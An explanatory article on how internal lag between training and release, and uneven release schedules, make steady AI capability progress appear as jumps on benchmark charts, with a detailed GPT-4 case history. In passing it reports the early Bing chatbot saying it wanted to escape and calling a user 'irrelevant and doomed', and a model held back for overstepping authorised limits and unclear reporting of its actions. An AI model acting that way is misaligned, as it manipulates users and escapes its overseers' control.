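# How internal development lag and release timing create apparent jumps in AI capability

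## How a frontier model goes from training to public benchmark scores

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose abilities are at or near the best any developer has reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company trains, tests and often uses a model privately before anyone outside can try it, and releases only some of the versions it makes. The public therefore learns about progress in steps. When a company releases a new model, testers run it on benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) and add its score to a chart.

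Some of those points land well above the ones before. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document of test results that accompanied the model, reported a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. Such a leap may have been just as abrupt inside the company, or it may have been the result of months of steady improvement that nobody outside could see. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of what happens to a model before its release and the dates of each stage.

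### From training run to release

Development begins with pretraining, usually the longest stage. The developer feeds huge quantities of text and other data to a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network predicts the data well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. That cost limits how many full-size training runs even a rich company can start.

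Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a usable assistant. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a good score. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data. A company can repeat post-training, so one pretrained model can yield several successively better versions without waiting for a new pretraining run.

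During both stages the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint records the model's numbers at one point in training. Engineers can test a checkpoint, go back to it after a failed experiment, or train it further in a different direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, calls these copies "snapshots" and also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Anthropic ran several of its biological-weapons tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the scores below the model's real ability.

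One product name thus covers many versions, most of which the company never releases. Many are unfinished checkpoints that later ones replace. Others are capable enough, but releasing them would require safety tests, safeguards, and enough computer chips to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial and competitive reasons. Anthropic has disclosed two internal models, called Model 1 and Model 2, that it has no plans to release.

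Internal testing runs alongside training. Anthropic generally evaluates several snapshots of a model as training proceeds, then judges the model's risk from the release candidate and the trend that led up to it. The company can therefore see how scores changed during training, while the public later sees only the released model's scores. Some outsiders also get access before release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, and Anthropic gave it the model's scores on 212 benchmarks.

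Staff may also start using the model for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by task, covering any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. That definition suits questions of oversight, but timing depends on the period before release, so here the term means a company's use of its own model for real work before or without public release. Internal deployment can begin before training ends. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview widely during the later part of its development.

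A developer can release a model in two steps or in two forms. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners without some of those safeguards. A limited release makes a model public knowledge while most people still cannot use it. A general release lets anyone use the model through a product or an API, the interface that lets other software call the model.

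Outside groups benchmark a model last, and the version they test may differ from the one first announced. When Epoch AI compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, it found no results for the original March 2023 GPT-4 on three of its chosen benchmarks. It used a June 2023 update for two of them and a more substantial April 2024 update for the third. If the updates were better than the original, the comparison understates GPT-5's improvement over the original GPT-4.

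| Stage | Date it produces | What outsiders usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Start and end of the run | Seldom either; often the date at which the training data end |
| Post-training | Completion of the final version | Seldom |
| Internal testing | Date of each checkpoint's scores | Final scores, mostly without dates |
| Internal deployment | First day of staff use | Occasionally |
| Limited release | First day of partner access | Usually |
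| General release | First day of public access | Always |
| Outside benchmarking | Publication of each score | Always |

Internal lag is the time between the completion of a model version and its public release. The completion date is the most useful date for measuring it but among the hardest to find, because companies seldom disclose it (OpenAI's GPT-4 is a well-known exception). Published dates sometimes set an upper limit on the lag. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Mythos 5.1, the point at which its training data end, and published the system card on 1 September. Training on data from June cannot have finished before June, so the lag was at most three months. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting publicly on internally deployed models, so what outsiders learn about the stages before release depends largely on what each company chooses to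 publish.

### Two measures of capability

Single benchmarks make poor long-term yardsticks, because models soon score close to 100% on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many into one scale, 41 of them in the version that Epoch AI described in mid-2026. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

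1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch AI's example of two equally difficult benchmarks, a rise from 140 to 150 on the index lifts the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skill. Because the same gain in capability can look much larger on one benchmark than on another, the index is a better place to look for jumps than a single benchmark. The index's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly as new data arrive. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index based on internal test results, so its numbers are not directly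 comparable with Epoch's.

METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long skilled people need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs the model six times on every task, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was about two hours and 17 minutes. The figure describes the difficulty of the work, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about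 every seven months since 2019. METR has few tasks long enough to test the strongest models, and it calls results above 16 hours unreliable. When Epoch launched its index, five points on it corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

Neither measure uses a model's release date in its calculation. Epoch AI fits its index to benchmark results alone. Both organisations plot models by public release date, so slow testing delays a point's appearance on the chart without changing its date. For example, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR added its time horizon eleven weeks later, on 3 February 2026. Some models never get a point, because METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public and does not promise to cover every release.

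A model's release date can depend on which event is counted. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a version release date of 16 April 2025, 117 days later. Epoch AI defines a model's publication date as the date of its publication, announcement or release, so anyone who plots publication dates mixes different kinds of event.

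A line through the best scores to date on either chart shows the public record, which is the best capability that released models have shown up to each date. It does not directly measure the internal frontier, which is the capability of the best model a company has on a given date, released or not.

### When a rise counts as a jump

Most new records surprise nobody, so a useful definition of a discontinuity has to compare an advance with what the earlier trend led people to expect. AI Impacts, a research group that has looked for sudden advances across the history of technology, measures this difference in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years it actually took. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago, had been growing by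 two a year, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

An apparent jump occurs when a release raises the record public score by more than the recent trend would give for the release interval, which is the time since the previous public release. For AI models, it makes sense to measure the jump in months. Its size is the number of months the rise would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the release interval. If the record had been rising by one ECI point a month, and a model released three months after the last one raised it by eight points, the apparent jump would be five months.

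A company that publishes nothing for a year and then releases a model with a year's worth of improvement has not produced a jump by this measure, even if the launch feels dramatic. AI Impacts applies the same rule to its own cases, so a century's expected progress that arrives all at once after a century of no progress does not count as a jump.

Uncertainty about the trend also makes the measure uncertain. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to the researcher's judgement and calls a departure "robust" only when it is clear and the trend is established, because a point off the line means little when the earlier data are sparse or noisy. The data in AI charts are both. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 with an uncertainty interval from 155.4 to 165.8, so an excess of two or three points over the trend may be just measurement error.

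### Gradual inside, or sudden inside as well

The claim to be tested is that capability inside a company rises fairly steadily, and that release timing turns the rise into steps. The company builds a series of better versions but releases few of them, so each public model is several versions ahead of the last. If the company also takes less time to release a finished model than it did with the previous one, the time between the two releases is shorter than the development time between the two models, and capability appears to jump.

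On the rival account, some jumps are just as sudden inside the company. A much larger pretraining run or a new training method might improve a company's best model by many months' worth of progress at once, without the company ever having had a model of intermediate ability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that advances worth more than ten years of past progress are rare, with around five verified examples. That is a reason to doubt enormous leaps, but it has little bearing on jumps of a few months. Five months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic's interpretation was that the model had shifted the company's trend line upward once without making later progress faster. The rival account would predict such a shift, but the first account might too, because a trend line through finished models doesn't show how the rise built up in the months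 before.

If release timing explains an apparent jump, unreleased versions built between two public models should have scores between theirs, and the jump should shrink when the chart dates each model by its completion instead of its release. For the same total progress, companies that release often should show smaller steps than companies that release seldom. Employees, who had worked with the intermediate versions for months, should find the public's surprise a little puzzling. If the jump was also sudden inside the company, the gap should remain after the chart includes unreleased versions and uses completion dates, and employees should remember being surprised themselves.

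Intermediate checkpoint scores don't by themselves show that progress was gradual. Every training run climbs from no ability to the level of the finished model, so its checkpoints will nearly always include intermediate scores, even if all the progress beyond the company's previous best model came within a few days. The relevant measure is how long the internal frontier took to rise from the previous best model's level to the new one's. A three-week climb looks gradual to the engineers who watch it daily, but it looks like a vertical line on a chart that covers several years.

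Both explanations can apply to the same release. In an apparent six-month jump, four months might come from release timing and two from an advance that surprised the model's developers.

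## How delayed and infrequent releases turn steady progress into steps

If a company's best internal model improved at a perfectly steady rate, any unevenness in its public record would have to come from its release schedule. No real company's progress is that regular, but this hypothetical case gives a baseline for estimating how much of an apparent jump comes from release timing.

### Steps from a steady climb

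Suppose the internal frontier, F, rises at a constant rate g. The closest available estimate of g is the rate at which the public record rises. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between December 2021 and December 2025. The record rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that, with a 90% confidence interval of 13 to 18 for the later rate. A more recent Epoch AI fit covers only reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and gives 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. At 15.5 points a year, the frontier rises about 1.3 points a month.

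Release number k takes place at time tₖ, but the company completed that model earlier, at tₖ − Lₖ, where Lₖ is the internal lag. Suppose that each released model was the company's best on its completion date. The public record then stays at F(tₖ − Lₖ) until the next release, and each release raises it by

step = F(tₖ − Lₖ) − F(tₖ₋₁ − Lₖ₋₁) = g × [(tₖ − tₖ₋₁) − (Lₖ − Lₖ₋₁)].

The term in square brackets is the release interval minus the change in lag. This equals the development interval, which is the time between the two completion dates. The size of a step is therefore the rate of progress multiplied by the development interval.

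If the lag stays the same, the development interval equals the release interval. Releases 2, 6 and 12 months apart then raise the record by about 2.6, 7.8 and 15.5 points. The company works at the same speed in all three cases, and none of the steps is an apparent jump.

Between releases, the internal frontier keeps advancing but the public record does not change. The hidden gap between the two is largest just before a release, at g × [(tₖ − tₖ₋₁) + Lₖ₋₁], and falls to g × Lₖ just after it. For a company with a three-month lag and a release every six months, the gap grows to 11.6 points, drops to 3.9 on release day and starts growing again. It never closes, because a newly released model is already three months old. The same lag produces a larger gap when progress is faster. At the slower rate before April 2024, a three-month lag left a gap of only 2.1 points just after a release.

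The same reasoning applies to METR's time horizon, except that the horizon multiplies over each interval instead of rising by a fixed amount. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2.8 over a six-month development interval and 6.7 over an 11-month one. On a chart with a linear vertical axis, equal multiplications appear as taller and taller steps, so regular progress can seem to become jumpier over time.

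### When the lag changes

Suppose a company released its last model seven months after developing it and the next only two months after, and the two releases came six months apart. The development interval is 6 + (7 − 2) = 11 months, so the step is about 14.2 points. Outsiders who expected six months of progress, or 7.8 points, see almost twice that.

The months of progress in a step equal the development interval. Subtracting the release interval from it leaves Lₖ₋₁ − Lₖ, so under steady progress the apparent jump, in months, equals the fall in lag, which is five months here.

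| Release interval | Lag, previous → new | Development interval | Step | Hidden gap, before → after | Apparent jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3 → 3 months | 2 months | 2.6 points | 6.5 → 3.9 points | none |
| 6 months | 3 → 3 months | 6 months | 7.8 points | 11.6 → 3.9 points | none |
| 12 months | 3 → 3 months | 12 months | 15.5 points | 19.4 → 3.9 points | none |
| 6 months | 7 → 2 months | 11 months | 14.2 points | 16.8 → 2.6 points | 5 months |
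| 6 months | 2 → 7 months | 1 month | 1.3 points | 10.3 → 9.0 points | −5 months |

The bottom row shows the opposite case. When a company starts holding finished models for longer, it releases a disappointing one, and observers may conclude that progress has stalled even though the company's internal progress hasn't changed.

Postponing a release lengthens both the development lag and the interval between releases. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but held it back. 梁 (2026) reports in *你放假，AI在进化*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, that the model fell short of OpenAI's thresholds for staying within its authorised limits and for telling users clearly what it had done. The delay won't make the step in capability bigger if OpenAI eventually releases the same finished model, because the lag and the release interval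 will have grown by the same amount.

When a release is delayed, the apparent jump comes with the next model. Suppose a company that releases a model every six months, with a three-month lag, postpones one release by three months but keeps the next on schedule. The postponed model arrives nine months after its predecessor with six months' worth of progress. The next model also brings six months' worth but arrives only three months later, which makes an apparent jump of three months. If the company uses the delay to improve the postponed model, that model's completion date also moves back, and some of the extra progress arrives with it instead.

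With frequent enough releases, the steps merge into a curve. The public record at time t is then F(t − L), and its slope is

g × (1 − dL/dt),

where dL/dt is the rate at which the lag changes. A constant lag makes dL/dt zero, so it shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. If the lag shrinks by one month every six months, the public slope is 7/6 of the true one, or 18.1 points a year instead of 15.5. If the lag grows by one month every four, the public slope falls to 11.6.

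This gives a way to check whether a shrinking lag could have caused the acceleration of April 2024. The slope rose by a factor of 1.85, so the lag would have had to shrink by 0.85 months every month, or more than 16 months between April 2024 and the last record in Epoch AI's data, in November 2025. The best public models of early April 2024 would therefore have had to be at least 16 months old, meaning that their developers had completed them before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. This is very hard to believe, because one of those models was GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4. If the lag had instead fallen by three months over the same period, it would have raised the public slope by roughly 15%. The true rate of internal progress would then have been about 13.4 points a year, which is still within Epoch AI's confidence interval.

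More frequent releases can also look like acceleration, even when the lag is constant. Between releases, the public record falls further behind internal progress, by an extra half of the release interval on average. A company that switches from yearly releases to one every two months cuts that average from six months to one. This raises its public record by an average of five months' worth of progress, about 6.5 points, and makes any line fitted across the switch steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this effect with a version of its analysis that draws a straight line between successive records instead of holding the score flat until the next release. The main finding, an acceleration on three of four measures, also held in that version.

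### Several companies on one chart

Most charts combine all companies' releases into one public record. Suppose three equally capable companies with equal lags each release a model every six months. If they stagger their releases two months apart, the combined record rises in steps of 2.6 points, although each company's own record rises in steps of 7.8. If all three release on the same day, the combined record also rises in steps of 7.8.

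A weaker company can smooth the record only if it is close enough to the leader. Suppose it launches midway between the leader's six-monthly releases. If its internal frontier is one month behind the leader's, its model raises the record by two months' worth of progress and leaves four for the leader's next release. If it is four months behind, its model does not raise the record.

OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting models in Epoch AI's data on reasoning models, so rivals' releases smoothed the overall record only a little, but they did shrink some steps. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat the company's previous best by 4.4 points but raised the overall record by only 2.4, because Google DeepMind had released Gemini 2.5 Pro about two weeks earlier. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, similarly reduced the step at GPT-5.2 Pro from 4.8 points to 2.0.

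Rivals sometimes launch models at almost the same time instead of taking turns, and then only the higher score can raise the record. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026 (Oxford e-Research Centre, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, just under the existing record, and GPT-5.3 Codex raised that record by about 1.2 points. The two companies launched models within hours of each other again on 22 September, though Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, describes those as cheaper versions of the flagships, which need not set records.

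Infrequent releases also make it harder to measure how far a follower trails a leader. In July 2026, scaling01 tried to estimate how far behind Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was. Its preliminary score fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which were released a month apart. The lag was 5.3 months if Kimi K3 was matched to GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months if it was matched to GPT-5.4 Pro. Fitted trend lines gave 6.1 months.

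The measured gap between models also depends on the threshold for counting them as level. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or 6.2 months at 15.5 points a year. Its headline figure was four months because it counted an open model as level with any earlier leader that was not significantly better. When it required a strictly higher score, it got six months. Such gaps between companies don't directly measure internal lag, but a longer lag at the leading companies would shrink them without changing who is really ahead.

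### What a random date shows

Someone who checks the state of AI on a random day will usually land in a long gap between releases. If gaps alternate between 2 and 10 months, the average gap is 6 months. But the long gaps fill 10 of every 12 months, so a random day has a 10 in 12 chance of falling in one. The average length of the gap around a random day is therefore (2/12 × 2) + (10/12 × 10), or about 8.7 months.

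Mathematicians call this the waiting-time paradox or the bus paradox. *The Waiting-Time Paradox* (Masuda and Porter, 2020) illustrates it with a bus timetable that has six 4-minute gaps and three 12-minute gaps per hour. Only a third of the gaps are long, but a passenger who arrives at a random time has a 60% chance of arriving during one. The effect disappears when all the gaps are equal. The probability theorist William Feller explained that people usually go wrong by treating the interval as arbitrary, when only the moment of arrival is. *Size bias for one and all* (2013) repeats his explanation.

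*Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (Masuda and Hiraoka, 2020) derives the general formula for the average wait, ⟨τ²⟩ / (2⟨τ⟩), where τ is the length of an interval and the angle brackets mean an average. For intervals of 2 and 10 months, the average wait is 4.3 months, compared with 3 months if releases came every six months. By symmetry, the average time since the last release is also 4.3 months, which raises the average hidden gap. With a three-month lag, that gap is 7.8 points under the regular schedule and 9.5 under the irregular one, although both companies make the same number of releases and the same progress.

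Releases that follow the longest gaps contain the most progress. Masuda and Hiraoka's paper includes a translation of a 1922 essay by the physicist Torahiko Terada, who noticed that the Tokyo tram arriving after a long wait was always packed, because passengers had been gathering at the stop, while the one right behind it was half empty. Someone who starts following AI on a random date is more likely to do so during a long gap between releases, so the next step they see averages 8.7 months' worth of progress, or 11.2 points, compared with an average of 7.8 over all releases.

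### How much lag can explain

Adding up every step from release 0 to release n makes the lags in between cancel out. The total rise in the public record is

g × [(tₙ − t₀) − (Lₙ − L₀)].

Only the lags at the two ends remain. Since a lag can't fall below zero, shortening it can add at most g × L₀ to the public record, and only once, so release timing can't sustain a faster trend. A company that eliminated a seven-month lag would gain 9.0 points. Over one year, that would make its public progress look 58% faster than its internal progress. Over five years the difference would be 12%, and over ten years 6%.

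There is no equivalent limit on how long a lag can grow. While it grows, the public record rises more slowly than the internal frontier. If a company stopped releasing models, its public record would stay flat while its hidden gap grew by g every year.

### When the internal frontier is uneven too

Internal progress is uneven, since a larger pretraining run can improve a company's best model all at once. Suppose that post-training adds 10 points a year at a steady rate and a new pretrained model adds another 5.5 points once a year, for a long-run rate of 15.5 points a year. If the company releases a model every six months with a constant lag, the steps alternate between 5 and 10.5 points. The larger steps are about two months' progress above trend, even though release timing hasn't changed.

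The arrival of reasoning models looks like a real case of uneven progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight kinds of curve on each of its four measures. On three of the measures, the best fit was a separate straight line for reasoning models, with both a one-off jump and a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Epoch AI's more recent fitted lines show a jump of 4.7 points in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, equal to nearly nine months of progress at the previous pace. A sudden nine-month fall in lag could in principle produce a jump of that size, but not the steeper trend that followed.

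Even this acceleration varied with what the tests measured. Progress sped up on the three measures that are heavy on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A company's internal frontier may therefore jump in one subject and rise smoothly in another.

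Companies also run several projects in parallel, so a released model may not have been their best when it was completed. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) noted that the public would not get that model for months. The formula then needs another term. If qₖ is the number of points by which release k fell short of the company's best model on the same date, the step changes by −(qₖ − qₖ₋₁). If a company releases a model three points below its best and then releases its best, the second step grows by three points. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a fall in lag of 2.3 months. Choosing the best of many private versions can also enlarge a step.

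In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their largest models because of legal uncertainty, and that this made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was. This was a guess about unreleased models, but withholding them would have that effect, because followers would be compared only with the leader's released models.

Finally, g differs between companies. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's scores had been rising by 14.3 points a year and Anthropic's by 18.1, or 25 if Claude Mythos Preview is included. With a constant lag, a six-month interval would give a step of about 7 points at OpenAI and 9 at Anthropic, or 12.5 if the higher estimate is right. One model can change the estimate this much, which is a reason to measure each company's trend without the release being tested.

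### Do larger steps follow longer development intervals?

If release timing explains the steps, the size of each step between a company's releases should be roughly g times the development interval. A much larger step would point to a sudden internal advance, or to a company that had stopped holding back its best model. If step size had no relation to development interval, the steady-progress account would be wrong.

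Completion dates are not published, so the release interval has to be used in place of the development interval. The table shows the results of this rougher test on Epoch AI's published scores, starting with the first record after o1-mini.

| Record-setting model | Days since previous record | Rise in points | Rise expected at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
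| o3 | 16 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| o3-pro | 55 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 61 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 23 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The interval and the rise match poorly, with a correlation of only 0.28 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none), which turns slightly negative without o1. Measurement error could account for much of this. The average step is 2.2 points, while the 90% confidence intervals for individual scores are roughly three to six points wide. Overestimating a score also makes the step up to it too large and the next step too small. The test would work better on development intervals of about a year, where the expected step of about 15 points is much larger than the measurement error.

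Mixing companies also weakens the test, because the formula describes one company with one internal frontier. Among OpenAI's record-setting models alone, each measured against the company's previous best, the correlation rises to 0.58. That is encouraging, but it comes from nine steps and depends mostly on the two longest intervals.

The two smallest rises in the table also show that the release interval can overstate the development interval. OpenAI released o3-pro 55 days after o3, and GPT-5 Pro 61 days after GPT-5. Each Pro model is a version of the earlier model that uses more computing time per answer, so most of the development was already complete when the earlier model came out. Their development intervals may have been close to zero, in which case gains of half a point or less are about what the formula predicts.

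## What the documented dates show about time between training and release

GPT-4 is the best-documented of the few models whose internal dates are public. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model "finished training" in August 2022, about seven months earlier. Those seven months count from the end of pretraining, but the version the public received was much newer.

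### GPT-4 before its release

Around March 2022, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 as a test run for its completely rebuilt training system, according to its GPT-4 launch announcement a year later. It then trained GPT-4 on the new system. In summer 2022, OpenAI showed a new model to Microsoft, its largest backer. Jordi Ribas, who led Microsoft's work on search and AI, remembered it as significantly more powerful than GPT-3.5, according to Endicott's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model that powers the new Bing*.

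In mid-2022, Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build an AI that could pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, which American school students take for university credit. He expected this to take two or three years, but by September GPT-4 was answering 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions correctly, as he recalls in *The Age of AI has Begun* (on SHRM's website). From August, OpenAI also recruited more than 50 outside experts to test the model for dangerous behaviour. A few outsiders therefore knew roughly what GPT-4 could do about half a year before the public did.

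The New York Times, in an article reprinted by Khaleej Times, reported that GPT-4 was "nearly ready" by mid-November 2022 and that OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023. The article drew on people with knowledge of the company. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

OpenAI has given two different figures for the length of this preparation. One version of its system card lists eight months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", while the current version lists six. The launch announcement also gives six months for "iteratively aligning" the model. OpenAI began this work in early August, a little over seven months before the launch.

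The figures are compatible if they cover different work. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, said the company spent about six months after pretraining making the model safer and easier to use (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). The current system card has a footnote, missing from the version that gave eight months, about safety work that began even earlier, such as tests of earlier checkpoints. OpenAI may have first counted all the safety work and later only the main period.

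### What "finished training" meant

The phrase "finished training" has confused people more than the number of months between training and release. If it means that GPT-4 was ready for release in August 2022, OpenAI held a finished product for seven months. But it may mean only that pretraining had ended, in which case OpenAI was still building the product for much of that time.

The evidence strongly suggests that the documented end of training was the end of pretraining. Lowe explicitly counted the six months of fine-tuning from that point. In the system card, OpenAI compares an early version, trained only to follow instructions, with the launch version, and says it retrained the model after the experts found problems. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by researchers at Microsoft, likewise describes the early GPT-4 it studied as still "in active development".

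OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT's users to refine GPT-4, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. The launch version of GPT-4 can't have been complete before then, and it must have existed by 10 March 2023. GPT-4 was released on 14 March, so its internal lag was between four days and about 15 weeks.

GPT-4 nevertheless already had much of its ability in August. OpenAI reported that the model's capabilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings of the model's answers) did not improve its exam results and could lower them. Gates's biology test is consistent with this. Measured by exam scores, OpenAI's best internal model probably reached GPT-4's level about seven months before any published result did.

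The pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Further training raised its accuracy to about 60%, compared with 30% for an earlier version. Because this improvement came later, a chart of TruthfulQA scores would show a shorter lag before release than a chart of exam scores for the same model.

### The Bing chatbot as a test of readiness

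Microsoft gave part of the public an early GPT-4 in February 2023. The day after GPT-4's official launch, Microsoft confirmed that its new Bing chatbot had been running on the model for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. The chatbot was already notorious by then. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love, said it wanted to escape the search engine, and claimed that Roose was unhappily married. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of using the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

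Bing's bad behavior in February is evidence against the idea that GPT-4 had been fit for release since August. Microsoft had early access and a great deal of money at stake, so it would presumably have used a well-behaved version if one had been available. But the evidence is indirect. Microsoft adapted the model itself, perhaps from an old checkpoint, and accounts conflict over how much it trained the model on human feedback before launch. OpenAI's own version may have behaved much better by February. Bing does show that a model with much of GPT-4's ability could still be embarrassing to release six months after pretraining ended.

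Some people in India may have used GPT-4 before ChatGPT was released. On 23 November 2022, a user there complained on Microsoft's support forum that its chatbot had written "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023), though it is uncertain whether that user was talking to GPT-4. Microsoft at first denied that its Indian tests had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it, according to a New Yorker investigation relayed in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The investigation also found that Microsoft had gone ahead without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI #16* recounts the same episode. The tests added nothing to the public record of AI capability, because outsiders didn't know which model they were using and so couldn't benchmark it.

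### What the public saw in the meantime

ChatGPT was the system most people saw. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, partly because they feared a rival would launch one before GPT-4 was out. They chose GPT-3.5 for it, which OpenAI had trained around eight months earlier, and hoped users' feedback would help improve GPT-4.

Some OpenAI employees expected little interest in ChatGPT because they used more advanced systems every day and thought a chatbot built on an old model might seem boring. Two months after its release, it had more than 30 million users. Release timing partly explains why they misjudged the response, since they were already used to abilities that were new to the public. But ChatGPT's success also owed a lot to being free and easy to use, which capability charts don't measure.

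GPT-4 was released 104 days after ChatGPT and was clearly better. Release timing creates an apparent jump only when the lag between training and release gets shorter, so a long lag for GPT-4 would not by itself explain the size of the step. The lag was about eight and a half months for the GPT-3.5 model in ChatGPT and a little over seven months for GPT-4, a difference that accounts for only about one month of extra progress. Developers had already been able to use earlier GPT-3.5 models in 2022. If one of those counts as the previous release, the lag rose and release timing explains none of the step.

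The dates are rough because OpenAI said only that it had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago", but they suggest that most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from GPT-4's much larger training run. The long lag before release hid that progress but did not make it look much more sudden than it was.

### Other documented lags

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, on 14 February 2019 but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. The full model was already finished in February and OpenAI had no product to build around it, so the company spent nearly all of the wait studying the risks and watching how people used the smaller versions. Because OpenAI published the full model's scores in February,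 the delay affected access to the model much more than public knowledge of its capabilities.

Anthropic has written that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the race between AI companies. An immediate release would have given the public a capable chatbot about half a year before ChatGPT. Claude became generally available on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. The 10 to 12 months between Claude's initial training and its release included further training to improve it as well as deliberate waiting.

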